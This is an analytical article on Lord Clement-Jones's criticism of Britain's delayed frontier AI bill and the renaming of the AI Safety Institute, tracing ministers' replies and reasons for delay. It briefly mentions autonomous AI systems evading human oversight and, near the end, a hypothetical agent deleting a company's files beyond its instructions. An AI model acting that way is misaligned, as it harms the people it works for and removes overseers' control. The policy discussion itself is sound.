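# Lord Clement-Jones on Britain's delayed frontier AI bill and the renaming of the AI Safety Institute

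## The promised law on the most powerful AI models, and the peer who keeps asking for it

Lord (Timothy) Clement-Jones is a Liberal Democrat member of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the British Parliament, where he speaks for his party on the digital economy. Since 2024 he has pressed the Labour government to keep its promise from that year's general election to pass a law placing binding requirements on the few companies that build the most powerful AI models. By early December 2026 the government had published no such bill. He has also objected to ministers' decision in February 2025 to rename the AI Safety Institute, the state body that tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute (AISI under either name).

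Lord Clement-Jones became a life peer in 1998, chaired the Lords select committee on artificial intelligence in 2017–18, and co-chairs the all-party parliamentary group on AI, an informal forum for members of both Houses. He is also a paid consultant on AI policy to DLA Piper, a multinational law firm where he was London managing partner from 2011 to 2016, and he declares that interest when he speaks. The interest is real, but it doesn't obviously give him a reason to favour or oppose regulation, because new rules make work for lawyers while many of a commercial firm's clients would rather not have them. Since 2025 he has chaired the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which collects royalties for writers, so he has more of a stake in the dispute over AI and copyright than in the frontier AI bill.

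"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. They are called general-purpose because one model can write, program and answer questions, whereas older systems each did a single job. A model at the frontier in 2024 is well behind it two years later, so a law on frontier AI can't simply list products and must define who has to obey it in some other way.

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded AISI in 2023, the year it hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The European Audiovisual Observatory put the institute's funding for evaluating the risks of new models at £100 million. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons (2024), leading developers had voluntarily committed to let the institute test frontier systems before public release. No statute created the institute or required companies to give it access. The Conservatives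 otherwise relied on existing regulators to cover AI within their own fields. But the European Audiovisual Observatory recorded that the same government had suggested targeted binding requirements for the small number of organisations building highly capable general-purpose systems, so Labour was not the first to suggest this.

A British government usually announces its bills in the King's Speech, which opens each session of Parliament. Ministers write the speech and the monarch reads it out. The Institute for Government's *What was in the 2024 King's Speech?* explains that ministers can later introduce bills the speech left out. On a contested subject, a department will often publish its proposals for comment first, and it may publish a draft bill before the real one. Both Houses then debate the bill and can amend it, and it becomes law with royal assent.

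On 9 September 2024, Lord Clement-Jones introduced a private member's bill, which is a bill brought by a member who is not a minister. It covered the public sector's use of algorithms and automated systems to make decisions, not how companies develop frontier models. Few private members' bills become law, as the law firm Bird & Bird's *New Private Members Bill on AI in the public sector* points out, but they can put pressure on a government.

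### The manifesto and the King's Speech

Labour published its manifesto on 13 June 2024, as LBC's *Labour commits to introducing AI regulation for tech giants* (2024) reported that day. It promised to make the development and use of AI safe by introducing "binding regulation" of the "handful of companies" behind the most powerful models. The same sentence also promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. The pledge appears in the chapter on the economy, the Labour Party's *Kickstart economic growth*, directly after a plan for a new office to help regulators keep up with technology.

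Labour won the election in July, and the King opened Parliament on 17 July. The UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024) used softer wording than Labour's earlier promise. Ministers undertook to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" that would "place requirements on those working to develop" the most powerful models. The change from "binding regulation" to "requirements" matters less than it might seem, since a requirement in an Act of Parliament is binding anyway. The change from introducing a law to seeking to establish one matters more, because it commits the government only to trying. "Appropriate" also leaves open what the law would contain.

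The layout of the published speech supports the same reading. The government printed the name of a bill in square brackets after most of its legislative plans. The sentence on workers' rights, just before the one on AI, ends with "[Employment Rights Bill]", but no bill name follows the AI sentence. Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024) reported the same day that the government had "stopped short of proposing any specific laws", in a programme of more than 35 bills. Joe Jones's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (2026) later called the commitment "somewhat more tentative" than the manifesto's.

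Within a fortnight of the King's Speech, two ministers had described the government's plans for an AI bill in firmer terms than the speech, which could fairly be read as promising only an attempt at one. On 26 July Peter Kyle, then secretary of state at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), said in a written statement that the speech had set out an "intention to legislate in line with our manifesto commitment" (UK Parliament, *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, 2024). Four days later Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, a junior minister in the department, told the Lords that "we will establish legislation", according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2024), a website that republishes parliamentary records. She left out the words "seek to", which had qualified the commitment in the speech.

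### What the first version was to contain

The government never published the text of the bill. Outsiders know about it from ministers' remarks and press reports, which agree fairly well on the main points.

Kyle's July statement gives the fullest official outline of the law. It would apply to the small number of developers of the most powerful models, focus on "the AI systems of tomorrow and not today", and avoid new rules for people and firms that merely use AI. It would also put AISI "on a statutory footing". Ministers can rename, redirect or close a body without that footing by their own decision, but they generally have to go back to Parliament to change a remit set in statute.

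By the autumn the plan had narrowed to two measures. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, drawing on media reports, listed them as making companies' existing voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turning AISI into an arm's-length body, which the state funds but a ministry does not run day to day. Kyle said much the same at a *Financial Times* conference in November 2024. He thought the voluntary testing agreements were working but wanted a legally binding element for the leading developers, Tech Monitor reported. According to Computing, he had also assured technology firms that this would not be a "Christmas tree bill", Westminster slang for a bill to which everybody adds a favourite extra.

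City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* reported that, in practice, the bill would have required companies to submit large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to the institute for testing. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* described the same duty and said it was meant to catch models that might endanger humanity or help people with bad intentions. Kyle had mentioned a related requirement in 2024 for frontier laboratories to release their safety data. Sarah Olney, a Liberal Democrat MP, quotes him on it in PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high* (2025).

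The bill would perhaps not have changed much for a company that was already cooperating. Frank Hersey (2024) reported in *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law* that Kyle told MPs in early December 2024 that developers would not face stricter conditions on safety testing once the voluntary framework became law. The bill would have made a difference to a company that refused to cooperate, or that cooperated for a while and then stopped. Hersey also reported Kyle as saying that the legislation would be "broad", to avoid over-regulation. That is hard to reconcile with the narrow bill he was describing elsewhere, unless he meant loosely worded rather than wide in scope.

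Without a text, it is unclear how strong the law would have been. The unknowns include how it would have defined the most powerful models, the penalty for withholding one, and whether AISI could have delayed a release after a bad result or only reported the result.

Some peers may have expected much more than the narrow plan. On 30 July 2024 Lord Clement-Jones asked Baroness Jones whether the planned AI legislation would give British citizens safeguards on live facial recognition equivalent to those in the EU. His question concerned how police and businesses use AI, which the bill Kyle had outlined four days earlier would not have covered. She replied that data protection, equality and human rights law already covered the technology, but added that privacy would "come forward when the future legislation is being prepared". In the same exchange, which Parallel Parliament reproduces in full,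 she told one peer that ministers would take up payment for musicians and writers when they consulted on the new law, and another that the House would debate AI in official decision-making once it had the draft. She also told the Conservative front bench that the legislation would be "highly targeted" on the safety risks of the most powerful models, and it is difficult to see how one short bill of that kind could have covered the other subjects too.

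### From "shortly" to no bill

The consultation slipped first. Kyle wrote on 26 July 2024 that the government would "shortly launch a consultation on these legislative proposals". On 14 October another DSIT minister, Feryal Clark, promised "a full public consultation shortly" in a written answer, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In the government's reply to a Commons committee's report on AI governance, ministers agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said they would shortly publish proposals for binding regulation, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

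City AM reported that people had originally expected the bill before Christmas 2024. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer with his own private member's bill on AI regulation, recalled in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026) that a draft was to be ready at the end of that year. Kyle's public timetable was looser. At the November conference, he spoke of legislating the following year, within the current session of Parliament.

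Christmas passed without a draft. Early in 2025 the press reported a delay to the summer. City AM, citing three Labour sources, wrote of "at least summer 2025". The law firm Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025) covered the delay by 6 March. The summer date came from unnamed party sources, not a ministerial statement, so it carries less weight as a commitment than the promises of 2024.

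In June 2025 the government's plan changed from a short bill to a larger, later one. Lewis Silkin's *AI regulation update* (2025), dated 17 July, reported that clients should expect a "more comprehensive" bill and that Kyle was delaying it until the next parliamentary session. The session that opened in July 2024 was unusually long, and the firm did not expect the next King's Speech until May 2026.

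On 21 July 2025, almost a year after Kyle promised a consultation "shortly", Lord Holmes asked in the Lords when the government would publish it and when a bill would follow (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Around the same time, the science minister, Lord Vallance, said "we remain committed to bringing forward AI legislation". Olney quotes that line in PoliticsHome and attributes the identical sentence to Kyle on 26 July 2024. Kyle's written statement of that day contains the promise to consult exactly as she quotes it, but not this sentence, so her date may be wrong or he may have used the words elsewhere.

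Writing in September 2025, just after Liz Kendall had replaced Kyle as secretary of state, Olney complained that there was neither a bill nor a consultation. She said the department had answered her written question about the consultation's date with a general account of its attitude to regulation.

After that, ministers stopped giving dates. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025) quotes a minister telling the Lords on 17 November 2025, "I cannot confirm the timing of any such Bill," and adding that the government did not speculate about legislation ahead of future sessions. Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025), citing Politico, reported that Kendall came close to confirming early in December that there would be no AI bill. The magazine's headline described the bill as "scrapped", though its text used the weaker phrases "very unlikely" and "all but confirming".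 The government's official position did not change. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that on 19 January 2026 the junior minister Kanishka Narayan, asked about the department's timetable, replied that the government "does not speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary sessions" and pointed to rules that already applied to AI.

That spring Lord Holmes said about twenty months had passed since the first King's Speech, with "no bill, no consultation and very little comment". He mentioned that the government had signalled a consultation again in late autumn 2025, which had not appeared either.

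The second King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, included plans for bills on cybersecurity, health data, digital identity, facial recognition and police reform. It did not include an AI bill or, this time, even a sentence about seeking to establish one. Joe Jones called the bill "conspicuously absent", given how often the government had committed to some form of AI legislation.

A government can introduce bills that were not in the speech, so the May 2026 speech did not rule out a frontier AI bill. In October, ministers tabled a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. Elle Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and to test their platforms. Compulsory testing was the core of the bill that Kyle had described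 two years before, so the clause qualifies any claim that the government has done nothing in law. But it is an addition to a bill on another subject, and ministers tabled it without the public consultation they had promised for the frontier AI bill.

By then Britain had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham. On 30 November 2026 he told the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question prime ministers, that nations must agree on the principle of human control over AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Two days later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would first seek common international safeguards, using its 2027 G20 presidency, and only then bring in dedicated domestic legislation.

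## What he argues the delay shows, and how ministers reply

Lord Clement-Jones's first comment on the missing bill was mild. On 22 July 2024, five days after the King's Speech, he told the Lords he hoped it was "a mere timing issue" that the speech mentioned AI legislation but included no bill, according to Hansard's *King's Speech (4th Day) Debate* (2024). He asked what the government intended, and hoped it would not treat regulation as necessarily the enemy of innovation. Baroness Jones replied eight days later, promising a public consultation on the details and then legislation, as Parallel Parliament shows. His questions became sharper as the consultation failed to appear.

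### His questions and the answers, January 2025 to February 2026

In January 2025 the Lords debated the Data (Use and Access) Bill. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, complained that ministers were legislating on data before they had settled their policy on AI. Lord Clement-Jones agreed, and regretted that the bill was not "flying in tandem with an AI Bill", according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill*. The amendment concerned inferred data, meaning what companies use software to guess about customers from data they already hold. The frontier AI bill that Peter Kyle had outlined would not have covered that subject, so the AI bill Clement-Jones wanted that day was wider than the one Labour had promised. Later in the debate he asked for a review of whether Britain needed an offence of digital identity theft. Lord Vallance, the science minister, replied that existing laws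 such as the Fraud Act 2006 already covered it, and ministers gave Clement-Jones similar answers over the next year.

Lord Clement-Jones also challenged ministers over the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025, where sixty countries signed a declaration but Britain and the United States did not. On 29 April he asked how much confidence peers could now have that an AI bill would require AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe", as the declaration put it. He pointed out that Britain had hosted the Bletchley summit and signed the communiqué of its successor in Seoul, and asked whether the government was "now going backwards". Lord Vallance said it was "most certainly not", according to Hansard (2025), and cited AISI's testing of models and its links with similar bodies abroad. When another Liberal Democrat, Baroness Kramer, asked which words in the declaration the government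 had objected to, Lord Vallance offered to write to her.

That exchange is weak evidence for either side. Declining to sign a statement of aspirations has little bearing on a domestic bill, and a law on testing a few companies' models would not make AI inclusive. But Lord Vallance gave no reason for the refusal in his answer, and the previous government set up the institute he cited.

Lord Clement-Jones's question of 21 July 2025 was better, because he took its premise from the government. In February Kyle had described state-sponsored hackers using AI to write malicious code and criminals using deepfakes for fraud, and called these "real, tangible harms, happening right now". Lord Clement-Jones read the passage out and asked why, if so, ministers were not taking a much more urgent approach to regulation. Lord Vallance agreed that the matter was urgent. According to Parallel Parliament, he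 pointed to work already done through the Online Safety Act, the Data (Use and Access) Act and the Crime and Policing Bill. He said that a wider AI bill needed "due consideration" and that it would be "very wrong to try to rush this". He added that the government would launch a consultation.

On 17 November, the day before a group of peers was to hold its first meeting with ministers on AI and copyright, Lord Clement-Jones said the talks would be meaningless without a bill the following year. He asked whether the lack of one would not "demonstrate the influence of big tech" on the government. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a junior minister at DSIT, answered that it would be "premature to decide the nature or timing of legislation" before the talks had finished, according to Parallel Parliament.

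On 26 January 2026 peers discussed superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence in every domain. Lord Clement-Jones quoted the manifesto and said that 18 months later peers had seen neither the consultation nor a draft. He asked how the government could "credibly claim to be taking superintelligence seriously" when it could not even publish a consultation. Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records Baroness Lloyd's reply that existing regulators covered most AI systems and were already acting. She said the data protection regulator had issued guidance on AI, and the medicines regulator was setting up a scheme for trying out AI medical devices. She added that the government did not speculate on future legislation but would keep peers informed "should and when" it brought forward a consultation. Six months earlier, Lord Vallance had promised a consultation without that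 condition.

Three days later, in a debate on an international moratorium on superintelligence, he called the government's response "inadequate" because ministers focused on how people use AI rather than how companies develop it. According to Hansard, he ended by asking whether "competitive pressures" would override the need to keep humanity in control. Baroness Lloyd said that AI had to remain "secure and controllable", but also that Britain's ambition to lead in developing and deploying it was "the way that will keep us safest of all", the Church Times reported. She did not explain there why leading would make Britain safer, and his complaint was that competition works against safety.

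She had also praised the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, a treaty that would bind Britain to make AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. "Fine words, my Lords," he said on 3 February, and asked when Britain would ratify it. In Hansard's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026), another minister, Lord Leong, listed the international bodies that Britain works with but gave no date. Lewis Silkin noted that Britain had signed the convention while Joe Biden was still the American president, so the government had left a second commitment unfinished.

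### Whether the argument holds

Lord Clement-Jones's questions of July 2025 and January 2026 are part of one argument. Labour promised a binding law, and ministers say that AI is already doing harm and that worse may follow, but they have published neither the law nor the consultation that was to come before it. He concludes that the government isn't serious about its own warnings, because if it believed them it would at least have published the consultation.

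Lord Clement-Jones is right about the promise and the lack of a bill text, and neither minister disputed these facts. On 29 January, he was slightly imprecise in dating the promise of "binding regulation" to July 2024. Those words come from the June manifesto, and the King's Speech in July used softer language.

The premise about harm is weaker. Kyle's examples in February 2025 were hacking and fraud by people using AI that already existed, whereas he had aimed the bill at future AI. Compulsory testing might have caught a model unusually good at writing malicious code, but it would have done much less to stop a fraudster using a deepfake of somebody's boss. A minister could therefore think the present harms urgent and this bill less urgent. Lord Clement-Jones avoids this problem in the January 2026 version of his argument, which concerns superintelligence, the kind of future system the bill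 was meant for. But ministers had said less about that danger. In a written answer of December 2025, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, Baroness Lloyd said only that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence and that the possibility "must be taken seriously".

Lord Clement-Jones's argument depends most on its last step, which infers a lack of seriousness from the government's silence, and most of the ministerial replies dispute that inference. Lord Vallance's list of other Acts answers it only in part. Those laws deal with matters such as illegal content on social media and the handling of personal data, and none of them obliges a developer to have a frontier model tested before release. His warning against rushing is a fair reason to take time over a bill, but a poor one for not publishing a consultation, which is how a government collects advice when it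 doesn't yet know what the bill should contain. He did say that a rushed consultation would also go wrong, but a full year had already passed since Kyle promised one "shortly".

A worse problem with Baroness Lloyd's appeal to existing regulators is that Lord Vallance had already ruled it out as an answer. When a Conservative peer asked him on 29 April 2025 what the AI bill would cover, he said that it would not deal with anything existing regulators could do, and would look instead at artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, and at "new, cutting-edge AI". Guidance on data protection and a scheme for medical devices are among the things the bill was going to leave to existing regulators, whereas Lord Clement-Jones had asked about the kinds of AI it was meant to cover.

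Later evidence also counts against her reply. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called the legal landscape "patchy and confused", and found that the law does not target those who create and shape AI systems. The committee, which has members from both Houses, was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress, so its finding applies only indirectly to frontier models. A government spokesperson made a more direct concession that month, saying that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient" (quoted in Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026).

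Her other answer was that governments do not speculate about legislation in future sessions. This is a standard formula, and it would be unfair to read much into it. But Kyle had discussed timing in November 2024, as had Lord Vallance in April 2025, when he promised the consultation "later this year". Ministers adopted the formula only after those dates had become embarrassing, and it doesn't cover a consultation, which isn't legislation.

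So the last step holds if "not serious" means not serious about legislating, but fails if it means not serious about the danger. Baroness Lloyd told peers in November 2025 that AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models and worked closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, and a government indifferent to the risk would be unlikely to fund that work. Lord Clement-Jones tends to shift from the first meaning to the second, most obviously in the "credibly claim" question.

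### The reported reasons for the delay

If ministers did take the risk seriously, something else must have held the bill back. The explanation that got most attention was that they were delaying it to please Donald Trump's administration. The Guardian reported this in February 2025, citing anonymous Labour sources. Jackson (2025), in *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*, cites that report along with a warning the following month from Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Onwurah had understood that the bill was "coming soon" but was no longer sure. Her committee had asked Lord Vallance whether the bill's absence was a response to attacks on Europe's approach by J.D. Vance, the American vice-president, and Elon Musk. In its public reply, DSIT did not mention the United States and said it was still refining its proposals and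 would consult "in due course".

Onwurah had no party interest in embarrassing Labour ministers, which makes her suspicion more credible than an opponent's, but it was still a suspicion, and the dates only partly support it. The consultation was already late when Trump won the election in November 2024, so his victory can't explain the first few months of delay, and Kyle was still promising a bill later that month. The explanation fits the first half of 2025 much better. It is harder to apply to 2026, because in June of that year Trump signed an order on government vetting of new frontier models, and peers urged British ministers to follow him, according to Westminster Brief. Ministers tabled their clause on inspecting and testing AI companies in October, which would make sense if American objections had eased, but they still produced no frontier AI bill.

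Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, publicly gave a related reason on 6 December 2026, when he told the BBC that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it took a legal step. He said that testing before release should not become a legal duty and that no single country could pass such a law alone, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying that it was "not as easy" as that. Constantin also relayed a report in The Guardian that officials feared AISI could lose its early access to American tools if there were a new regulator. This reason is more specific than "wrong to rush", and neither Lord Vallance nor Baroness Lloyd had given it in their replies to Lord Clement-Jones. However, it comes from a different prime minister's government,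 so it may not have been the reason in 2025.

Copyright explains part of the delay. The larger bill that ministers turned to in June 2025 was to cover copyright as well as safety, according to Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*. AI companies and the creative industries were far from settling their dispute over copyright, so a bill that had to wait for a settlement would be late. But ministers chose to combine the two subjects. They could have gone ahead with the short bill on testing, which didn't need an agreement on copyright.

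There is also decent evidence that the government didn't know what it wanted. Computing reported that, early in 2025, a senior Labour source said the government still had "no hard proposals" for the contents of the law. Kyle had described the bill's main points in public some months earlier. In April 2025 Lord Vallance spoke of a bill about the most advanced systems, but by July he was calling it "an AI Bill that would go across".

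The disagreement continued in October 2026, when *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Kanishka Narayan, by then AI minister in the cabinet, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. Breese reported that John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Tech Policy Press that this overstated the position. Training on unlicensed material exposes a developer to lawsuits from the owners, which is different from a ban. A ban on building such models in Britain would also not affect models that companies build in California and sell to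 British customers.

All of these reasons probably contributed to the delay at different times: indecision in 2024, American pressure early in 2025, copyright from that summer, and later the fear of losing access. None of them is a good excuse for not holding the consultation, and uncertainty about what to regulate is, if anything, a reason to hold one.

### The claim about big tech

Clement-Jones's accusation of 17 November 2025 needs more evidence than his argument about seriousness. Technology companies' capture of the government would explain the missing bill, but so would ministers' fear of Trump, deadlock over copyright or indecision, so the absence of a bill can't "demonstrate" influence by itself. He was talking that day about a bill that would answer the copyright talks, and he spoke as chair of the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, an interest he declared. It would therefore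 be a mistake to treat his remark as a finding about the frontier AI bill. Lord Holmes, a Conservative, had voiced a similar suspicion in March 2025, when he said the government seemed to be "siding instead with the US and Big Tech".

In the exchange of 26 January 2026, the Labour peer Lord Browne of Ladyton said that many of those developing AI had repeatedly asked for tighter controls on their own work. This is some evidence against the view that the industry simply wanted no law, but it is limited because companies can ask for regulation in public and lobby against the details in private.

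Reynolds's interview probably supports Lord Clement-Jones's argument more than anything he could cite at the time. If ministers hold back from legislating because companies might withhold their models, those companies have influence over the law, even if nobody has lobbied a minister. That would be fairly ordinary leverage, not capture. But if ministers expected Washington to cut Britain off, that would support Onwurah's explanation rather than Clement-Jones's.

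### Whether the complaint is partisan

Lord Clement-Jones sits for an opposition party, but he was making much the same complaint before Labour took office. On 22 March 2024, in a debate on Lord Holmes's private member's bill, he criticised the "timidity" of the Conservative government's policy paper on AI, which had given existing regulators a set of principles to apply but no new powers. With the Bletchley summit in mind, he said that it was one thing to talk about existential risk and "quite another" to talk about it and then not regulate, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill Debate*. He finished by asking "why are we not legislating?" and backed the bill, which would have created a central authority to look for gaps between regulators.

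That shows consistency, though not quite impartiality, since the Liberal Democrats were in opposition under the Conservatives too. The agreement of people with the opposite incentive is more telling. Viscount Camrose, a former Conservative minister in the department, said in January 2025 that he too regretted the lack of an AI bill. He had reason to embarrass Labour, but his own government had not legislated either. On the Labour side, Onwurah agreed, and in a debate on 4 June 2026 Baroness Alexander put what she called "robust questions for my own Government" about when the consultation would come. Another Labour peer asked why ministers had dropped the commitment for "a weaker approach".

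The Conservatives in that debate disagreed with each other. Lord Holmes wanted a law covering all sectors, while Lord Harper wanted a short one requiring existing regulators to adopt a set of principles. A third Conservative argued that a growing industry did not need more regulation.

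## Safety and security: his objection to the institute's new name

When Lord Clement-Jones asked about the delayed bill, ministers often pointed to AISI's work. Peter Kyle had announced on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute, and Lord Clement-Jones objected to the new name on 8 January 2026.

### What Kyle announced in Munich

Kyle announced the new name in a speech that the government published as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He said the name matched what most people would expect the institute to be doing. Its scientists were studying whether AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyber attacks. They were not looking into freedom of speech or "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination", which he implied was work for politicians. He also launched a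 criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

It was less clear whether anything apart from the name had changed. In a UK government press release the same day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security "from the start". Kyle told ITN, in a report by Brooksl, that he wanted to be "honest with the public about the work we're actually doing". Yet in the press release the government also called the announcement a "reset" and wrote that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

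Ten days later Kyle defended the name in a written statement, saying it better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on" (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). He added that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance, which was meant to ensure that the economy adopted AI responsibly. Kyle (2025) gave the same reasons in a letter to Chi Onwurah that day.

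"Always" is hard to reconcile with what the Conservatives published when they set up the institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four subjects for early evaluations: misuse by malicious people, societal impacts, the strength of a system's safeguards, and loss of human control. Societal impacts included biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy harms and psychological effects. The government's launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, promised that the institute would explore risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely.

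These were plans, and the policy paper said only that early evaluations would "likely" cover the four subjects, so Kyle could have been right about how the staff spent their time. But ministers did narrow the institute's purpose, even if its scientists continued the same experiments.

The government narrowed the institute's focus less than its press release suggested. The release's examples were weapons, cyber attacks and crime, which all involve someone with bad intentions. But in Munich, Kyle also said the institute wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and he called losing control of advanced systems "catastrophic". In his written statement he warned that risks might come "from the models themselves", and said the institute would be critical to dealing with them.

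### One sentence, eleven months later

Lord Clement-Jones made his remark in a debate that Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, had secured on keeping advanced AI controllable. In his question, Lord Fairfax cited a warning from the head of MI5 about autonomous systems that might evade human oversight (Hansard, 2026). Lord Clement-Jones said the government's response to such risks looked fragmented. As an example, he said the institute had been "inexplicably renamed", "muddling two distinct concepts". Hansard's *AI Systems* (2026) records no other comment from him on the name. Later in the speech, he called for binding legislation, better training and a broader definition of safety that would include "financial, societal, reputational and mental health risks, not just physical harm".

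He probably took that list from a briefing. In the transcript on Westminster Brief, another peer quotes the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a professional body for engineers, as saying that safety must "go beyond the physical" and consider the same four kinds of harm. Lord Clement-Jones cited the institution's figures on AI skills in his speech. The wording makes sense coming from engineers, because safety engineering has traditionally dealt with physical harm to people and property. It is a slightly odd demand to make of AISI, whose original remit already went well beyond physical harm. His definition would mostly restore what ministers had removed from that remit.

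"Inexplicably" is unfair, since Kyle had explained the name in a speech, a written statement and a letter. But he never properly explained why a body whose work wasn't changing needed a new name. Some observers looked to American politics for the reason. MacKenzie, in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*, noted that the change came just after J.D. Vance had criticised AI safety efforts at the Paris summit. The timing is suggestive, but Kyle's own reasons could still be true even though the new name also suited the Americans.

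Lord Leong, who replied for the government in January 2026, did not mention the renaming. He credited the previous government with establishing "the world-leading AI Security Institute", although the body took that name only under Labour.

Lord Clement-Jones had earlier chances to object to the new name, but it was evidently not high on his list of complaints. On the day of Kyle's speech, the foreign affairs think tank Chatham House published a podcast with him as a guest, *After Paris* (2025). Its published summary covers the summit and Britain's refusal to sign the declaration, but does not mention the institute. He also did not object to the name in his Lords exchanges with Lord Vallance between late April and July 2025, which Parallel Parliament collects. Hansard's *AI* (2025) records that Lord Vallance used the new name in an answer to him on 29 April. On 21 July he read out part of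 Kyle's Munich speech, but only the part about hackers and fraudsters.

### Are they distinct concepts?

The technical literature mostly treats safety and security as distinct. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and AI security as its ability to withstand deliberate attack. It illustrates the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, which the recipient recalculates to check for errors caused by noise. But an adversary could alter the message and attach a new checksum to match, so guarding against deliberate changes requires a code that depends on a secret key. Similarly, a self-driving car can be safe in normal traffic but vulnerable to hackers.

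Lord Clement-Jones has a point, because accidents and attacks call for different defences and it helps to know which an institute is working on. But the old name was also imprecise. Lin and colleagues observe that many people use "AI safety" as an umbrella term, and that the *International AI Safety Report*, which Kyle cited in Munich, includes malicious use under it. In 2023 the Conservatives likewise wrote that "both AI safety and security are in scope" for the Safety Institute.

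Kyle's use of "security" is even looser. Lin and colleagues mean protecting an AI system from attackers, whereas Kyle mostly meant protecting the country from people who use AI as a weapon or for crime. He also included loss of control, which can happen without an attacker. "Safety" already had an established sense broad enough to cover all of this, but "security" usually implies an adversary, as the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) pointed out. On that ground, the new name is more misleading than the old one.

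Lord Clement-Jones's own definition doesn't separate safety from security, though. He sorts harms by type, whereas the technical distinction depends on whether anyone intended the harm. If a criminal uses a deepfake to steal money, the loss comes under "safety" on his definition because it is financial, but Kyle put that sort of crime under "security". He could have avoided the overlap by limiting his definition to unintended harm.

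### Four cases

In the second case, an "agent" is a model that carries out tasks on its own, such as one that deletes a company's files when its user only asked it to tidy them.

| Case | AISI's 2023 remit | Remit since February 2025 | Lord Clement-Jones's definition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A model helps someone make a pathogen | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| An agent exceeds its instructions, with no attacker | Covered | Covered, despite the name | Covered if it causes a listed harm |
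| A hiring system is biased | Covered for advanced AI | Excluded | Covered |
| A chatbot harms a user's mental health | Covered for advanced AI | Unclear, probably not | Covered |

Nobody disputes that AI safety includes the risk of biological weapons. The 2023 paper covered them, and most ministers now give them as their first example. Lord Clement-Jones wants safety to include other harms as well as physical ones.

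The runaway agent is a safety problem in the technical sense, and the new name misleads most here because the institute's remit includes such problems. The Center for AI Policy concluded from the announcement that the institute would deal only with harms that have "a clear perpetrator", and compared this to ignoring whether an aeroplane is sound and worrying only about the pilot. That would have been a serious gap, but Kyle's speech already contradicted this reading. Baroness Lloyd's written answer *AI Security Institute* (October 2025) confirmed the wider remit, listing "risks from autonomous systems" alongside cyber, biological and criminal ones. The institute would presumably care less about one company's deleted files than about what the same behaviour could do in a more capable model. Lord Clement-Jones's definition covers the deleted files as a financial loss but does not specifically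 mention control. He addressed control elsewhere in his speech, quoting the computer scientist Stuart Russell on keeping power over entities more powerful than ourselves.

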